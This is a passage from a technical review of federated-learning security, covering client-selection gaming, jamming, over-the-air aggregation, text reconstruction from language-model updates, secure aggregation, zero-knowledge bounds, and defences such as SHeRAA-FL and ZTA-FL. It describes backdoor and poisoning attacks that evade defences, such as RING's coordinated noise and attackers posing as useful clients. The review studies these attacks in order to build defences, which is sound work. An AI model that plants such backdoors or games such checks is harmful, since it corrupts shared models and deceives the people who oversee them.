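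The server also has to know which class to protect and have examples of it. This is reasonable for a list of 14 categories but difficult for a rare disease that only two clinics have seen. The server cannot protect every class this way, because extra places for some clients have to come from others.

### Can an attacker make itself look useful?

If the server favours useful clients, an attacker has a reason to appear useful. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, warns that client selection "opens a new vulnerability" because malicious clients can adapt their behaviour or data to get chosen. For example, if a server prefers small updates, an attacker can plant a backdoor gradually through small updates.

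Severi and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker. Their poisoning clients gave false labels to examples of the target class, which would normally lower the clients' scores. A more patient attacker could train honestly until the server was likely to select it, and then start poisoning. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this problem in an earlier selection method and proposes judging clients by both their whole record and their last ten rounds, so that a client needs to do well on both to have a high chance of selection. In early rounds, however, the server has little information about any client and chooses almost at random.

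An attacker may be able to earn a high score without good data. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) studies schemes that pay clients according to their contribution. The attacker uses past versions of the shared model to predict the next one and submits an update that matches the prediction. The server rates this update highly because it resembles what the honest clients produce together. The attack worked against all five rating methods tested, including three that used the server's own validation data, and six countermeasures did not stop it. In one test, it raised the lowest-rated of ten clients to second place.

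The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study wanted money, and the final model stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues did not test the defence against blocking, but one of the methods they fooled rates each client by its model's accuracy on the server's data, which is close to the usefulness score. The same trick would therefore probably work against this defence. The attacker would take places meant for clients with real knowledge of the class, and could later use them to poison the model. Clipping would still limit the harm in each round, but a client selected twice as often could do about twice as much harm over the run.

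*Oort* (2020), a system that selects clients to speed up training, has two safeguards that might help. It caps the usefulness score so that one extreme value cannot dominate, and it stops selecting a client after a set number of rounds. Retiring clients makes sense when there are millions of phones, but if only ten reachable clients hold knowledge of a class, retiring them would eventually remove what the server is trying to keep.

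Favouring some clients also gives a dishonest server an excuse to choose clients for its own purposes. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes how a server can manipulate selection to learn about one client's update despite secure aggregation. Clients would therefore need a way to check that the server follows the agreed selection rule.

### Waiting for a missing update

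A server also has to decide how long to wait for a missing update. The server in Severi and colleagues' experiments continued with whatever updates arrived, which allowed the attacker to bias the model. If the server waits for every client, an attacker can stop training by blocking just one.

*FLINT* (2026) compares these two cases for clients on a 5G mobile network. The attacker cannot read the messages, but uses radio signals to infer what kind of model a client is training and to guide the jamming. When the server waited for all selected clients, jamming one client delayed the whole round but did no other harm. When the server updated the model as each message arrived, training continued with fewer updates, and the model's error stayed higher after the jamming stopped.

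Slowing messages down can also be enough. Li and colleagues describe attacks that reduce bandwidth or delay replies and significantly degrade the resulting model.

Networks without a server are vulnerable to selective jamming too. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found that jamming the best-performing vehicles did more harm than jamming random ones. Cutting every link lowered average accuracy from 80 to 68 per cent, and the worst vehicle's accuracy from 70 to 47 per cent. The vehicles could still train on their own data, so these drops show how much accuracy they had gained from cooperating.

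The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists some partial remedies. Clients can send extra coded information that lets the server recover some of what is missing, or switch to a backup channel when the usual one fails. A backup channel seems better against selective blocking because it delivers the actual update, as long as the attacker does not control it too.

### When the updates add up in the air

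Some proposed wireless systems give up separate messages altogether. In over-the-air aggregation, all the devices transmit at once on the same frequency and their radio waves add together. The server receives

$$y=\sum_k h_k p_k\Delta_k+z$$

where $h_k$ describes how the signal from device $k$ weakens and shifts on its way, $p_k$ is an adjustment that the device makes before sending, and $z$ is noise. If each device chooses $p_k$ to cancel $h_k$, the server receives roughly the sum of the updates. One transmission slot can serve many devices, which saves time, bandwidth and energy.

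*Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) explains that this method suits devices that share a receiver, such as machines on a factory floor. It does not fit easily into existing wireless systems, which send digital packets and are designed to keep devices' signals apart.

The method also removes most of the protection described so far. The server cannot check the tag on each update because it never receives the updates separately. In the ten-client example, it would receive only the total, 7 × 1 + 2 × 5 − 11 = 6, and could not compute a median or run Krum. An outsider with a transmitter could also add to the total. In *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (2025), three attackers among 50 devices reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. A different signalling method kept accuracy close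 to the level without an attack.

One remedy is to divide the devices into groups that transmit separately, so the server gets one sum per group. Suppose the ten clients form five pairs and the attacker is paired with one of the two clinics. The totals might be 2, 2, 2, 6 and −6. The server can discard the −6, but then it also loses that clinic's update. More groups would reduce such losses but use more of the bandwidth the method is meant to save.

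*Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSAC, a system designed to put all the attackers in the same groups. FedSAC compares each group's sum with an update that the server computes from clean data, as FLTrust does for single clients. Devices in rejected groups lose reputation, and the server groups the least reputable devices together. In simulations with six attackers among 40 devices, FedSAC was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate on small photographs than random grouping. The server has to know how many attackers there are.

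*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that FedSAC did not stop backdoors. With six attackers among 20 clients, the backdoor worked on 77 to 97 per cent of inputs with the trigger. The test was harder than FedSAC's own, which had a smaller share of attackers and covered only attacks on overall accuracy. FedSAC's scores presumably failed to distinguish the backdoored updates from honest ones. The number of groups does not explain the failure, because six attackers could fit into two of the five groups and the server kept only three groups, so perfect sorting would have excluded them all.

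Their own defence, Trust-Then-Inspect, uses separate transmissions only for suspect clients. Each client first sends a few statistics about its update. For images, these are the update's length, its direction relative to the shared model, and how much of it is concentrated in its largest 1 per cent of values. The server combines them into a trust score and ranks the clients by it. The top half transmit together over the air, the next 30 per cent send their updates separately, and the server excludes the bottom 20 per cent.

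The server then inspects each client's update one neural-network layer at a time, because a backdoor that looks normal in the whole update may stand out in a single layer. For each layer, it sorts the clients into two clusters and judges which is honest, mainly by comparing the clusters with the trusted clients' combined update. A client passes if it is in the honest cluster for at least 60 per cent of the layers. The server also records how often it accepts each client and eventually excludes those with low acceptance rates.

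Across four kinds of backdoor attack, the results were as follows:

| Task | Backdoor success without defence | With Trust-Then-Inspect | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 70–100% | 10–13% | 9% |
| News articles | 68–100% | 18–24% | 25% |
| Small photographs (simpler of two networks) | 77–96% | 9–11% | 10% |

The backdoors therefore became almost useless. With this network, accuracy barely changed on ordinary photographs but fell from 90 per cent to between 85 and 88 per cent on news articles. A round took 20.9 seconds, compared with 17.1 for FedSAC. The server also excludes four of the 20 clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking, and these may include honest clients with rare data.

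The main weakness is that the server relies on statistics from clients it does not trust. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker can shape its update to produce good statistics but cannot report statistics that don't match the update. An attacker who could report false statistics would join the trusted half, and the server would never see its update separately. Ma and colleagues suggest a trusted or authenticated reporting interface, but ordinary authentication would show only which client sent the report. To prevent false reports, hardware outside the attacker's control would have to compute the statistics and ensure that the client transmitted the same update.

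## Can the server check updates that it is not allowed to see?

Adding updates together over the air hides each one from the server as a side effect. Many digital systems hide updates deliberately, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. The usual method, secure aggregation, gives the server only the total, so it can't compare clients to find outliers. Researchers have found several ways to restore some checking, but they either limit the server to simple tests or require clients to trust another party.

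### What an update gives away

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, reconstructed private text from the update of a single client. The attacker is a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. The client trains Gemma-3-4B, an open language model, on one to eight passages of 16 tokens each. For some of the model's weights, the gradient is a product

$$G=Z^{\top}D$$

where each row of $Z$ is the model's internal representation of one token in the client's text, and $D$ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. Every column of $G$ is therefore a mixture of those representations. The attacker searches for text whose representations could produce the same mixtures. The recovered words overlapped with the originals by 92 to 99 per cent.

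The method works poorly once the text has about as many tokens as a representation has numbers, because almost any text then fits. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) still recovered exact sentences from a combined update, although adding up many clients' updates should make this harder. The attacker is an ordinary participant. Every client receives the shared model before and after a round, so the attacker can work out the combined update and subtract its own part. It then lists the words that occur, assembles candidate sentences, and tests whether each candidate's gradient is present in what remains. Subtracting the gradients of confirmed sentences makes the others easier to find.

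In a test with four clients that each held 32 short extracts from film reviews, the attack recovered 51 of the 128 extracts in its first pass and 100 after repeated subtraction. Secure aggregation would not have prevented this, because the attack uses only the total. But the attack is fully effective on only one family of language models, and recovery falls towards zero when the total covers a very large amount of text. Secure aggregation therefore protects clients much better in large rounds than in small ones.

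### Three updates and one total

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 60.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40 + 15 | 57 |
| B | 3 | −40 + 60 | 23 |
| C | 100 | −15 − 60 | 25 |
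| Total | 105 | 0 | 105 |

The masks cancel, leaving the server with the total, 105. Real systems draw masks from a very large range of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so any single message looks completely random.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL* how Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol handles lost connections. Clients give one another fragments of the secrets behind their masks. If C disconnects after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and B add up to 80. The remaining clients can help the server reconstruct the leftover masks, 15 and 60, and the server subtracts them to get 5.

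If the server could see the original updates, it could take the median and get 3. In the masked messages, A looks like the outlier and C falls in the middle. The average is 35, even though the two ordinary clients average 2.5. Three clients that each sent 35 would have produced the same total.

Lycklama and colleagues also point out that the original protocol protects the clients' privacy but does not guarantee a correct total. A hostile client can use inconsistent masks to change the result arbitrarily, whatever its update was.

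### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is no longer than some limit $B$. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, it first commits to each value $w$ in its update, using its mask $r$:

$$c=g^{w}h^{r}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from $c$. Multiplying commitments adds their contents, so commitments to 2, 3 and 100 multiply to a commitment to 105. The server can therefore still obtain the total. Each client also sends $g^{r}$, which lets the server check that the masks add up correctly.

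The client then proves that every value lies in a permitted range, that a further set of commitments contains the squares of the values, and that the squares add up to less than $B^2$. Without the range check, a client could choose a huge value whose square wraps around to a small number. If the limit is 5, client C cannot prove that 100 is within it, so the server discards C's update and gets a total of 5 from the others. If the masks do not add up correctly, the server abandons the round and tries again with different clients, so a saboteur could at least waste time.

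On a 16-processor cloud machine, a client took 5.5 seconds to prove that 8,192 values were each within range, and the server took 0.57 seconds to check. The proof added about 1 MB to the 0.5 MB of data. General-purpose proofs were under 1 KB but took more than three minutes to produce. RoFL's computation and data transfer grow in proportion to model size, so an image network with 273,000 parameters would need about three minutes and 35 MB per client in every round, and phones would be slower.

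After the clients have committed to their values, the server can save work by checking only a random sample. If 1 per cent of the 8,192 values are out of range and the server checks 5 per cent, it has a 98.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling works for limits on individual values but not for a limit on overall length, because a single unchecked value could make the sum of squares wrap around.

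In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients check one another. Each client hides its update as the starting point of a random curve and gives every other client one point on the curve. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line, and one point reveals nothing about where the line starts, but two points determine it. In this illustration, three participants each receive one column of points.

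| Client | Hidden start | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| C | 100 | 107 | 114 | 121 |
| Total | 105 | 117 | 129 | 141 |

Each participant adds up its column, and the sums lie on a line that starts at 105. Every client also distributes pieces of a proof that its update passes an agreed test, and the others can check the proof together without seeing the update. If C's proof fails, they leave out C's points, and the sums become 10, 15 and 20, on a line that starts at 5.

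EIFFeL defends against $m$ hostile clients by using curves that take $m+1$ points to determine. The server can correct false results if fewer than a third of the clients are hostile, because the true points all lie on one curve. The test can be any calculation on a single update, using only additions, multiplications and public settings. With 100 clients, ten of them hostile, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

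EIFFeL protects clients' privacy even if the server breaks the rules, but it relies on the server to reject invalid updates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a server has no reason to accept them. That assumption is reasonable for most providers, but it leaves clients unprotected against an operator who wants to poison the model.

They also assume that honest clients pass the test, since a client can check its own update beforehand and has no incentive to take part if it would fail. An honest clinic with unusual patients might find that its update fails, and it would then have to shrink the update or stay out.

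### Why a bounded update can still carry a backdoor

A norm bound limits an update's length, but it does not show that the update points in a helpful direction, that the client trained as instructed, or that its data are accurate. If the limit in the three-client example is 5, C can still send −5 and completely cancel the other two updates.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much a bound helps against backdoors that make a model misclassify certain unmodified images. The backdoors targeted both common images, such as ordinary handwritten 7s, and rare ones, such as 7s written in the European style. In each round, one client was hostile, out of 30 in the digit task and 40 in the task with small photographs.

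| Attack | Common images | Rare images |
|---|---|---|
| One magnified update, no bound | Works, but fades within a few rounds | Works, and lasts at least 200 rounds on digits |
| One update within the bound | Fails | Fails |
| An update within the bound in every round | Works on less than 10% of images | Works on half the images after 75 rounds on digits, or 500 on photographs |

Honest clients have plenty of ordinary 7s, so their updates keep correcting the error. Hardly any of them have the rare images, so the attacker's small but persistent changes go uncorrected. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the backdoor became much more successful. A bound also protects less well when there are more attackers. With just over a quarter of clients hostile, the backdoor for common digits worked more than half the time.

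Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely in large systems, because an attacker would have to control more than 1 per cent of the devices to be selected regularly. This is a good argument for phones, but in a federation of hospitals the same members take part in every round, so one compromised hospital would be enough to mount a persistent attack.

The limit is hard to choose because honest updates shrink as training proceeds. RoFL can set it at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that clients report. This limit stopped the backdoors for common images without slowing training. But in the earlier example with ten clients, the median length is 1, so the two clinics with rare patients would have to shrink their updates from 5 to 1.5.

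### Splitting each update between two servers

With two servers, a client can split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each. C might split 100 into 740 and −640. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the two totals add up to 105. The servers can also test updates jointly, although neither holds a complete update. The clients have to trust that the servers do not collude.

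In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) describe ELSA, a system in which clients prove that their values are in range and two servers check each other. They consider it less efficient than their own design, DSFL, which uses no encryption. DSFL evaluates clients in groups and reduces the credit of those that deviate. It added 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB per round. Up to 30 per cent of clients in the tests were hostile, but they mainly used false labels or random noise, which are easier to detect than updates designed to stay within the range of honest updates.

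DSFL replaces an earlier scheme, LSFL, because Herath and colleagues found that a single dishonest client could expose everyone's updates. In LSFL, a client adds noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. If C's update is 100 and its noise is 10, the first server receives 110 and the second receives 90. The second server also gets the average of all the updates, 35. For each client, it halves the part it received, subtracts this average, and sends the result to the first server. For C, the result is 90/2 − 35 = 10.

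The first server cannot interpret that number without knowing the average. Suppose A's noise is 4, so its parts are 6 and −2. The first server learns the distance for A, −1 − 35 = −36. If A also reveals that its other part was −2, the first server can calculate that the average is 35. It can then work out that C's other part was 2 × (10 + 35) = 90 and C's update was (110 + 90)/2 = 100. Splitting the updates was sound, but the servers exposed C's update through a later message.

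### Calculating on encrypted updates

Some forms of encryption allow calculations on data without decrypting it. *SRFed*, by Lu (2026), uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one agreed calculation and nothing else. The clients create this key together, so no outside authority has to hold it. The server uses the key to measure how closely each layer of a client's model aligns with the same layer of the shared model. It then clusters the clients by these measurements, drops the outliers and combines the remaining models.

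SRFed assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to infer private data from what it receives. The server learns a measurement for each layer, which reveals less than the full update but more than a total would. Earlier functional encryption schemes needed a slow search to decrypt each result, and Lu changed the encryption so that a short calculation is enough. The attacks considered are again false labels and random noise, so it remains unclear how well SRFed defends against backdoors.

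A scheme that combines encryption with two servers can still leak clients' updates. ShieldFL, published as a defence that protects privacy and resists poisoning, measures how similar each client's update is to a reference, such as the previous round's combined update. In 2025, Wu, Luo and colleagues showed in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that ShieldFL leaks the updates. The first server adds the same noise to an encrypted update and to the reference, and the second server decrypts both. If the reference is 1, C's update is 100 and the noise is 70, the second server sees 71 and 170. It subtracts 71 from 170 and learns that C's update is 99 above the reference.

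The second server can do this for every client. Anyone who also knows the reference can then calculate all the updates. Every client knows the reference, because clients receive the combined update after each round, so a single client can undo the protection by helping the second server.

The obvious remedy is to use different noise for the update and the reference. Wu and colleagues reject it because they say the similarity calculation would no longer be correct. This seems too strong. For an update $a$, a reference $b$ and noises $r$ and $s$,

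$$(a+r)(b+s)=ab+as+br+rs$$

The first server knows $r$ and $s$, and ShieldFL's encryption lets it multiply encrypted values by known numbers and subtract the results. It should therefore be able to remove the last three terms without decrypting anything.

Their own repair uses fully homomorphic encryption, which can multiply encrypted values together. The first server multiplies the encrypted update by the encrypted reference and adds fresh noise to the products. The second server decrypts the noisy products, adds them up and returns the sum, and the first server then removes the noise. This also cuts the exchanges between the servers from four to two.

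The repaired scheme still needs two servers that do not collude and a trusted centre to create the keys. A server that breaks the protocol cannot read the updates, but it can falsify the result. The defence also has a weakness with or without encryption, because it always uses the update least like the previous combined update as its example of a poisoned one. In a round without an attacker, that update could come from a clinic with unusual patients.

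Other researchers had already found leaks in PEFL, another two-server scheme, and three members of Wu's team had reported leaks in LSFL. After three such failures, a claim that a scheme is both private and robust deserves little confidence until outsiders have examined every message the servers exchange.

### Checking inside an enclave

The server can avoid most of this mathematics by combining the updates in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, as the SEAR system does. In a typical design, each client checks a signed report on the enclave's software and encrypts its update so only the enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the updates, combines them with a robust rule and releases the new model. If the updates were 2, 3 and 100, it could return the median, 3, without showing the operator what each client sent.

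This is the most flexible approach, because ordinary software can compare the updates in any way. But the clients are hiding their updates from the server's operator, who has physical access to the machine and is therefore well placed to use Chuang and colleagues' low-cost attack on server processors. Google's Gboard system relies on similar hardware, so it too depends on how well the hardware withstands attacks by its owner.

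| Approach | What the server can test | What clients must trust for privacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Limits on values or length | The cryptography, and that few clients collude with the server | 5.5 s to prove and 0.57 s to check 8,192 values |
| EIFFeL | Any agreed test of a single update | That fewer than a third of clients are hostile | 2.4 s per round with 100 clients |
| DSFL | Deviation from other clients | Two servers | 55.9 ms and 1,088 KB per round |
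| SRFed | Similarity to the shared model, layer by layer | A server that follows the protocol | Encrypting every update and creating keys jointly |
| Enclave | Any comparison | The chip's maker and whoever holds the machine | Special hardware |

### Does privacy noise weaken a backdoor or hide it?

None of these methods stops the finished model from revealing something about the data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $A$,

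$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in A]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means one record can hardly change the result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail. To achieve this, the training program clips each record's contribution to a fixed maximum length and adds noise in proportion to that maximum.

Clipping and adding noise both matter. In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiment, clipping alone did not reduce the number of recovered sentences, while every level of noise they tried reduced it from 100 to zero. Kalikman and colleagues found noise less reliable when the attacker sees a single client's update. Using noise that barely affected the model's accuracy, they recovered 71 per cent of the words from one passage, but only 19 per cent from eight. They counted partial matches, which are easier to obtain than exact sentences.

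The same definition can also limit poisoning. Suppose a "record" means everything one client contributes during training, and somebody other than the client does the clipping and adds the noise. Leaving $\delta$ aside, $k$ hostile clients can then multiply the chance of any bad outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and a failure has a 1 per cent chance without an attack, one hostile client can raise it to at most 2.7 per cent and three to at most 20 per cent. With six, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee.

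Earlier experiments by Naseri and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues found that clipping and noise weaken backdoors in practice, and Xie and colleagues proved guarantees for federated learning. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and shows that noise can also help an attacker. In its setting, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it. A hostile client that skips the noise plants a strong backdoor, but its update stands out. If the client adds the noise as instructed, the backdoor is weaker, but defences that look for unusual updates often miss its update.

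Li and colleagues' attack, RING, avoids this trade-off. The hostile clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks normal and the backdoor survives when the server combines the updates. In tests against six defences on four image and text datasets, the backdoor worked on an average of 90.3 per cent of inputs with the trigger. One of the defences, Flame, clips updates and adds its own noise. All the countermeasures that Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy, and none worked in every setting.

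These findings are compatible because the guarantee against poisoning holds only if the attacker cannot choose the noise and few clients are hostile. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests, six of the 30 clients in each round were hostile, which is too many for the formula to guarantee any protection at $\varepsilon=1$, even if the server had added the noise.

Taking control of the noise away from clients would still remove the cover that RING exploits. An enclave could add the noise after combining the updates, but clients would then have to trust the enclave with updates without noise. Alternatively, clients could keep adding their own noise, and the recorder could use remote attestation of the kind Sentinel uses to check that the approved program generated it.

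## Which designs cover several layers at once, and how did they perform?

A defence at one layer can cover a weakness at another, as when remote attestation checks a client's noise. Several systems combine layers more broadly. Of these, SHeRAA-FL and ZTA-FL have the most detailed tests. Both use encrypted links, attestation, a trust score for each client and robust aggregation. They kept models accurate under attacks that defeated simpler rules, but they were tested only in simulations, with security chips imitated in software.

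### From a certificate to a trust score

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin, 2025) presents SHeRAA-FL, a system that trains a model to recognise types of network traffic, such as email, Netflix and Facebook audio calls. The clients are routers and firewalls. The system groups them into domains, each run by one organisation, such as a university with a router in every faculty.

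Before training, the server and the clients create keys and certificates, which they use to identify one another and encrypt their messages with TLS. Each client then prepares a report on itself. It hashes its training program, attestation program, certificate and dataset, counts the running processes and open network ports, and trains a quick test model on its own data. The attestation program also scans the dataset for backdoors by counting identical examples. If it finds too many, it removes them and notes a suspected backdoor in the report.

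The global server compares the client's domain, network address, certificate and attestation program with a list drawn up in advance, and removes any client that doesn't match. It then gives the others a trust score:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| The training program has the correct hash | 15 |
| The client has the fewest running processes or open ports in its domain | 5 |
| The scan found no backdoor pattern | 5 |
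| The test model is the best in the domain on the server's test data | 10 |
| The test model is not the best but scores above 60% | 5 |

The test model helps detect false labels, which attestation cannot do because the client still runs the genuine training program. A test model trained on false labels should do badly on the server's data. FLTrust's root dataset serves a similar purpose. The test-model check is less useful against a backdoor, which barely affects the overall score, and it penalises honest clients with rare data. It also gives the server a model trained on a single client's data, which could reveal some of that data.

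The attestation is weaker than the procedure Fedorkow and colleagues describe, because the client's own software calculates the hashes and the TPM mainly stores them rather than signing a chain of measurements. An intruder who controlled the operating system might therefore report the correct hash while running a different program. Ariffin acknowledges that a TPM protects only stored data, but prefers it to a trusted execution environment because most ordinary computers have a TPM.

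### Combining updates within each organisation

In each domain, the client with the highest trust score becomes the local aggregator. It checks the other clients' programs and datasets against the hashes that the global server received and excludes any client whose hashes have changed. It then combines the domain's updates in every round.

In the first round, the local aggregator looks for updates that make the model fail on at least two classes that its own model recognises. It treats such a failure as a sign that a client has trained on synthetic data with false labels, and gives all such clients a combined 10 per cent of the weight. An honest router that never carries two of the traffic types could also fail this test.

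If no client fails, those with trust scores below the domain's median share 20 per cent of the weight and the rest share 80 per cent. This reduces the low-scoring clients' influence only if they make up more than a fifth of the domain. In a domain of six clients with one below the median, that client gets 20 per cent and each of the others gets 16, so the least trusted client has the most influence.

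In the second round, the local aggregator combines the updates in six different ways, including plain averaging, the median and Krum. It tests the resulting models and uses the rule that produced the most accurate one for the rest of the training. This avoids having to guess which rule suits the data. But an attacker could behave honestly until the choice is final, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether a rule stops a backdoor.

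The global server then averages the models from the different domains. It checks each local aggregator's token, a code it issued earlier, but does not use a robust rule, so a hostile local aggregator could have as much power as the single attacker in Blanchard and colleagues' proof. The design protects an organisation from its own compromised routers much better than it protects organisations from one another.

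### What happens to an untrusted client's data

A client whose training program has the wrong hash must upload its raw data to the local aggregator or leave the federation. The aggregator passes the data to a trusted client in the same domain, which trains on it using the approved program. If no trusted client is available, the aggregator does the training itself.

The design aims to preserve the good data on a device with bad software. It also prevents the attacker from forging an update. However, an intruder who could change the training program could probably also change the dataset, and the trusted client would then train on poisoned data. Ariffin relies on the aggregation stage to limit the harm.

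Uploading data within an organisation weakens privacy, although neither the global server nor other organisations receive the data. This may be acceptable for a university whose IT department already manages all the routers. It is harder to accept in a hospital group, where one department may have no right to see another's records. The approach makes little sense for phones, whose owners don't belong to a common organisation.

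Choosing the aggregator by trust score adds another risk, because the score depends partly on what each client reports about itself. An attacker with a good dataset might win the role and then receive other clients' raw data.

### Tests with one to four attackers

Ariffin's main test used 671,326 packets of network traffic in ten classes. Six clients trained a small neural network for three rounds, all on one computer with a simulated TPM. The table shows the model's accuracy when some clients gave false labels to all their data. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of adopting one.

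| Rule | No attackers | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.4% | 72.3% | 46.5% | 26.2% | 4.7% |
| Averaging with known attackers given less weight | 90.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 82.4% |
| Median | 90.5% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 4.1% |
| Krum | 90.8% | 89.7% | 88.7% | 80.1% | 0.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 88.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.4% |
| SHeRAA-FL | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 86.4% |

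With four attackers among six clients, SHeRAA-FL lost 5.33 per cent of its original accuracy and Krum lost 99.6 per cent. This comparison is unfair to Krum, because the attackers were a majority and Krum's guarantee covers only one attacker among six clients. With up to three attackers, Multi-Krum came within 1.2 percentage points of SHeRAA-FL.

The second row is more informative. In that test, the server already knew who the attackers were, and giving their updates less weight was enough to keep accuracy at 82.4 per cent. Most of SHeRAA-FL's advantage over plain averaging may therefore come from knowing who the attackers are. For false labels, that information most likely comes from the server's test data. A comparison with FLTrust, which also uses trusted data, would have helped show how much SHeRAA-FL's other parts contribute, but the study did not include one.

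SHeRAA-FL also did well against forged updates. When four clients set all their models' parameters to zero, it kept 90.3 per cent accuracy, while Krum, Multi-Krum and the median fell to 40.8 per cent. A model that classified all traffic as Facebook audio would score about the same, because Facebook audio makes up 41 per cent of the packets. When four clients reversed their gradients, SHeRAA-FL kept 91.2 per cent accuracy, but Krum was almost as good at 90.7 per cent.

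No backdoor worked against SHeRAA-FL in the tests, while with four attackers the backdoor succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time against the other rules. But each figure comes from only five attempts, and a backdoor that worked 45 per cent of the time would fail all five about one time in 20. The test also favoured the defence, because each attacker replaced 20,000 examples with the same artificial pattern and the scan looks for identical examples. A small trigger added to otherwise different examples would leave no duplicates to count.

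The results were less consistent when attackers relabelled only the Facebook audio calls. They are given as F1-scores, where 1 means the model finds every call and never mistakes other traffic for one. With three attackers, SHeRAA-FL scored 0.86 and Multi-Krum 0.97. With four attackers, SHeRAA-FL scored 0.96 and Multi-Krum 0.32. There is no obvious reason why a defence should do better against four attackers than three, so chance probably has a large effect on these numbers.

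Training took 25 per cent longer than the other methods' average when there was no attack, and 28 per cent longer with four attackers. Peak memory use was 19 and 35 per cent higher, respectively, while processor use was about the same. A physical TPM and a real network would probably change these figures.

PeerJ's *Review History* (2025) shows that one reviewer criticized the first version for having no overhead measurements, no variances or confidence intervals, and too little discussion of earlier work on TPMs and trusted execution environments. The other reviewer asked how the researchers had handled the large differences in size between traffic classes. The journal accepted a revised version that added overheads and more datasets. The paper's results tables still give single values without a measure of variation, and its plans for future work include better handling of uneven and imbalanced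 data.

### Checking devices in every round

SHeRAA-FL does most of its attestation before training. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) presents ZTA-FL, which rechecks every device in each round. "Zero trust" means that a device is not trusted just because it is already inside the network. The system trains a model to detect intrusions into industrial equipment. Devices send their updates to regional servers called fog nodes, which combine them and pass the results to a central cloud server.

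Before each round, the device's TPM signs a token that contains the device's identity, the time, a random number and a measurement of its software. The fog node checks the token's signature and freshness and compares the measurement with an approved value. Manufacturers can register firmware updates in advance so that legitimate updates do not look like tampering. Unlike Sentinel's report, the token does not cover the model update, so the fog node cannot use it to verify that the approved software produced that update.

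The fog node also looks up the device's trust score in a database. A new device starts at 0.7 and gains 0.02 after each round in which its update looks better than average, up to a maximum of 1. A failed attestation or a rejected update halves the score. Any device below 0.6 goes into quarantine until it passes five attestations in a row, and then returns with a score of 0.65.

With these numbers, a single penalty drops even a device with a perfect score of 1 to 0.5 and puts it in quarantine. The five attestations needed to leave quarantine check the device's software, not its data, so a device with genuine software and poisoned data can pass all five and return.

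### Weighting updates by what the model pays attention to

To judge the updates themselves, the fog node uses SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. In an intrusion detector, the features might include the length of a connection or the number of packets. The fog node applies each device's update and calculates the importance of 40 features on a shared set of validation data. It then gives device $i$ a stability score

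$$s_i=1-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert\phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\phi_i$ lists the importance of each feature in the device's model, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference list, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the model relies on the expected features. If an attacker has taught the model to ignore a feature that normally reveals intrusions, the score should fall.

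The fog node rejects updates that score more than two standard deviations below the mean. It weights each remaining update by its stability score, its accuracy on the validation data and the square root of the number of examples on the device. If the combined model's accuracy falls to 80 per cent of its previous level or lower, the fog node restores the previous round's model.

The rejection rule has a problem when there are many attackers. Suppose a share $p$ of the devices are hostile and get lower scores than honest devices. If the fog node calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from all the devices, the average hostile score $\bar{s}_h$ satisfies

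$$\frac{\mu-\bar{s}_h}{\sigma}\le\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

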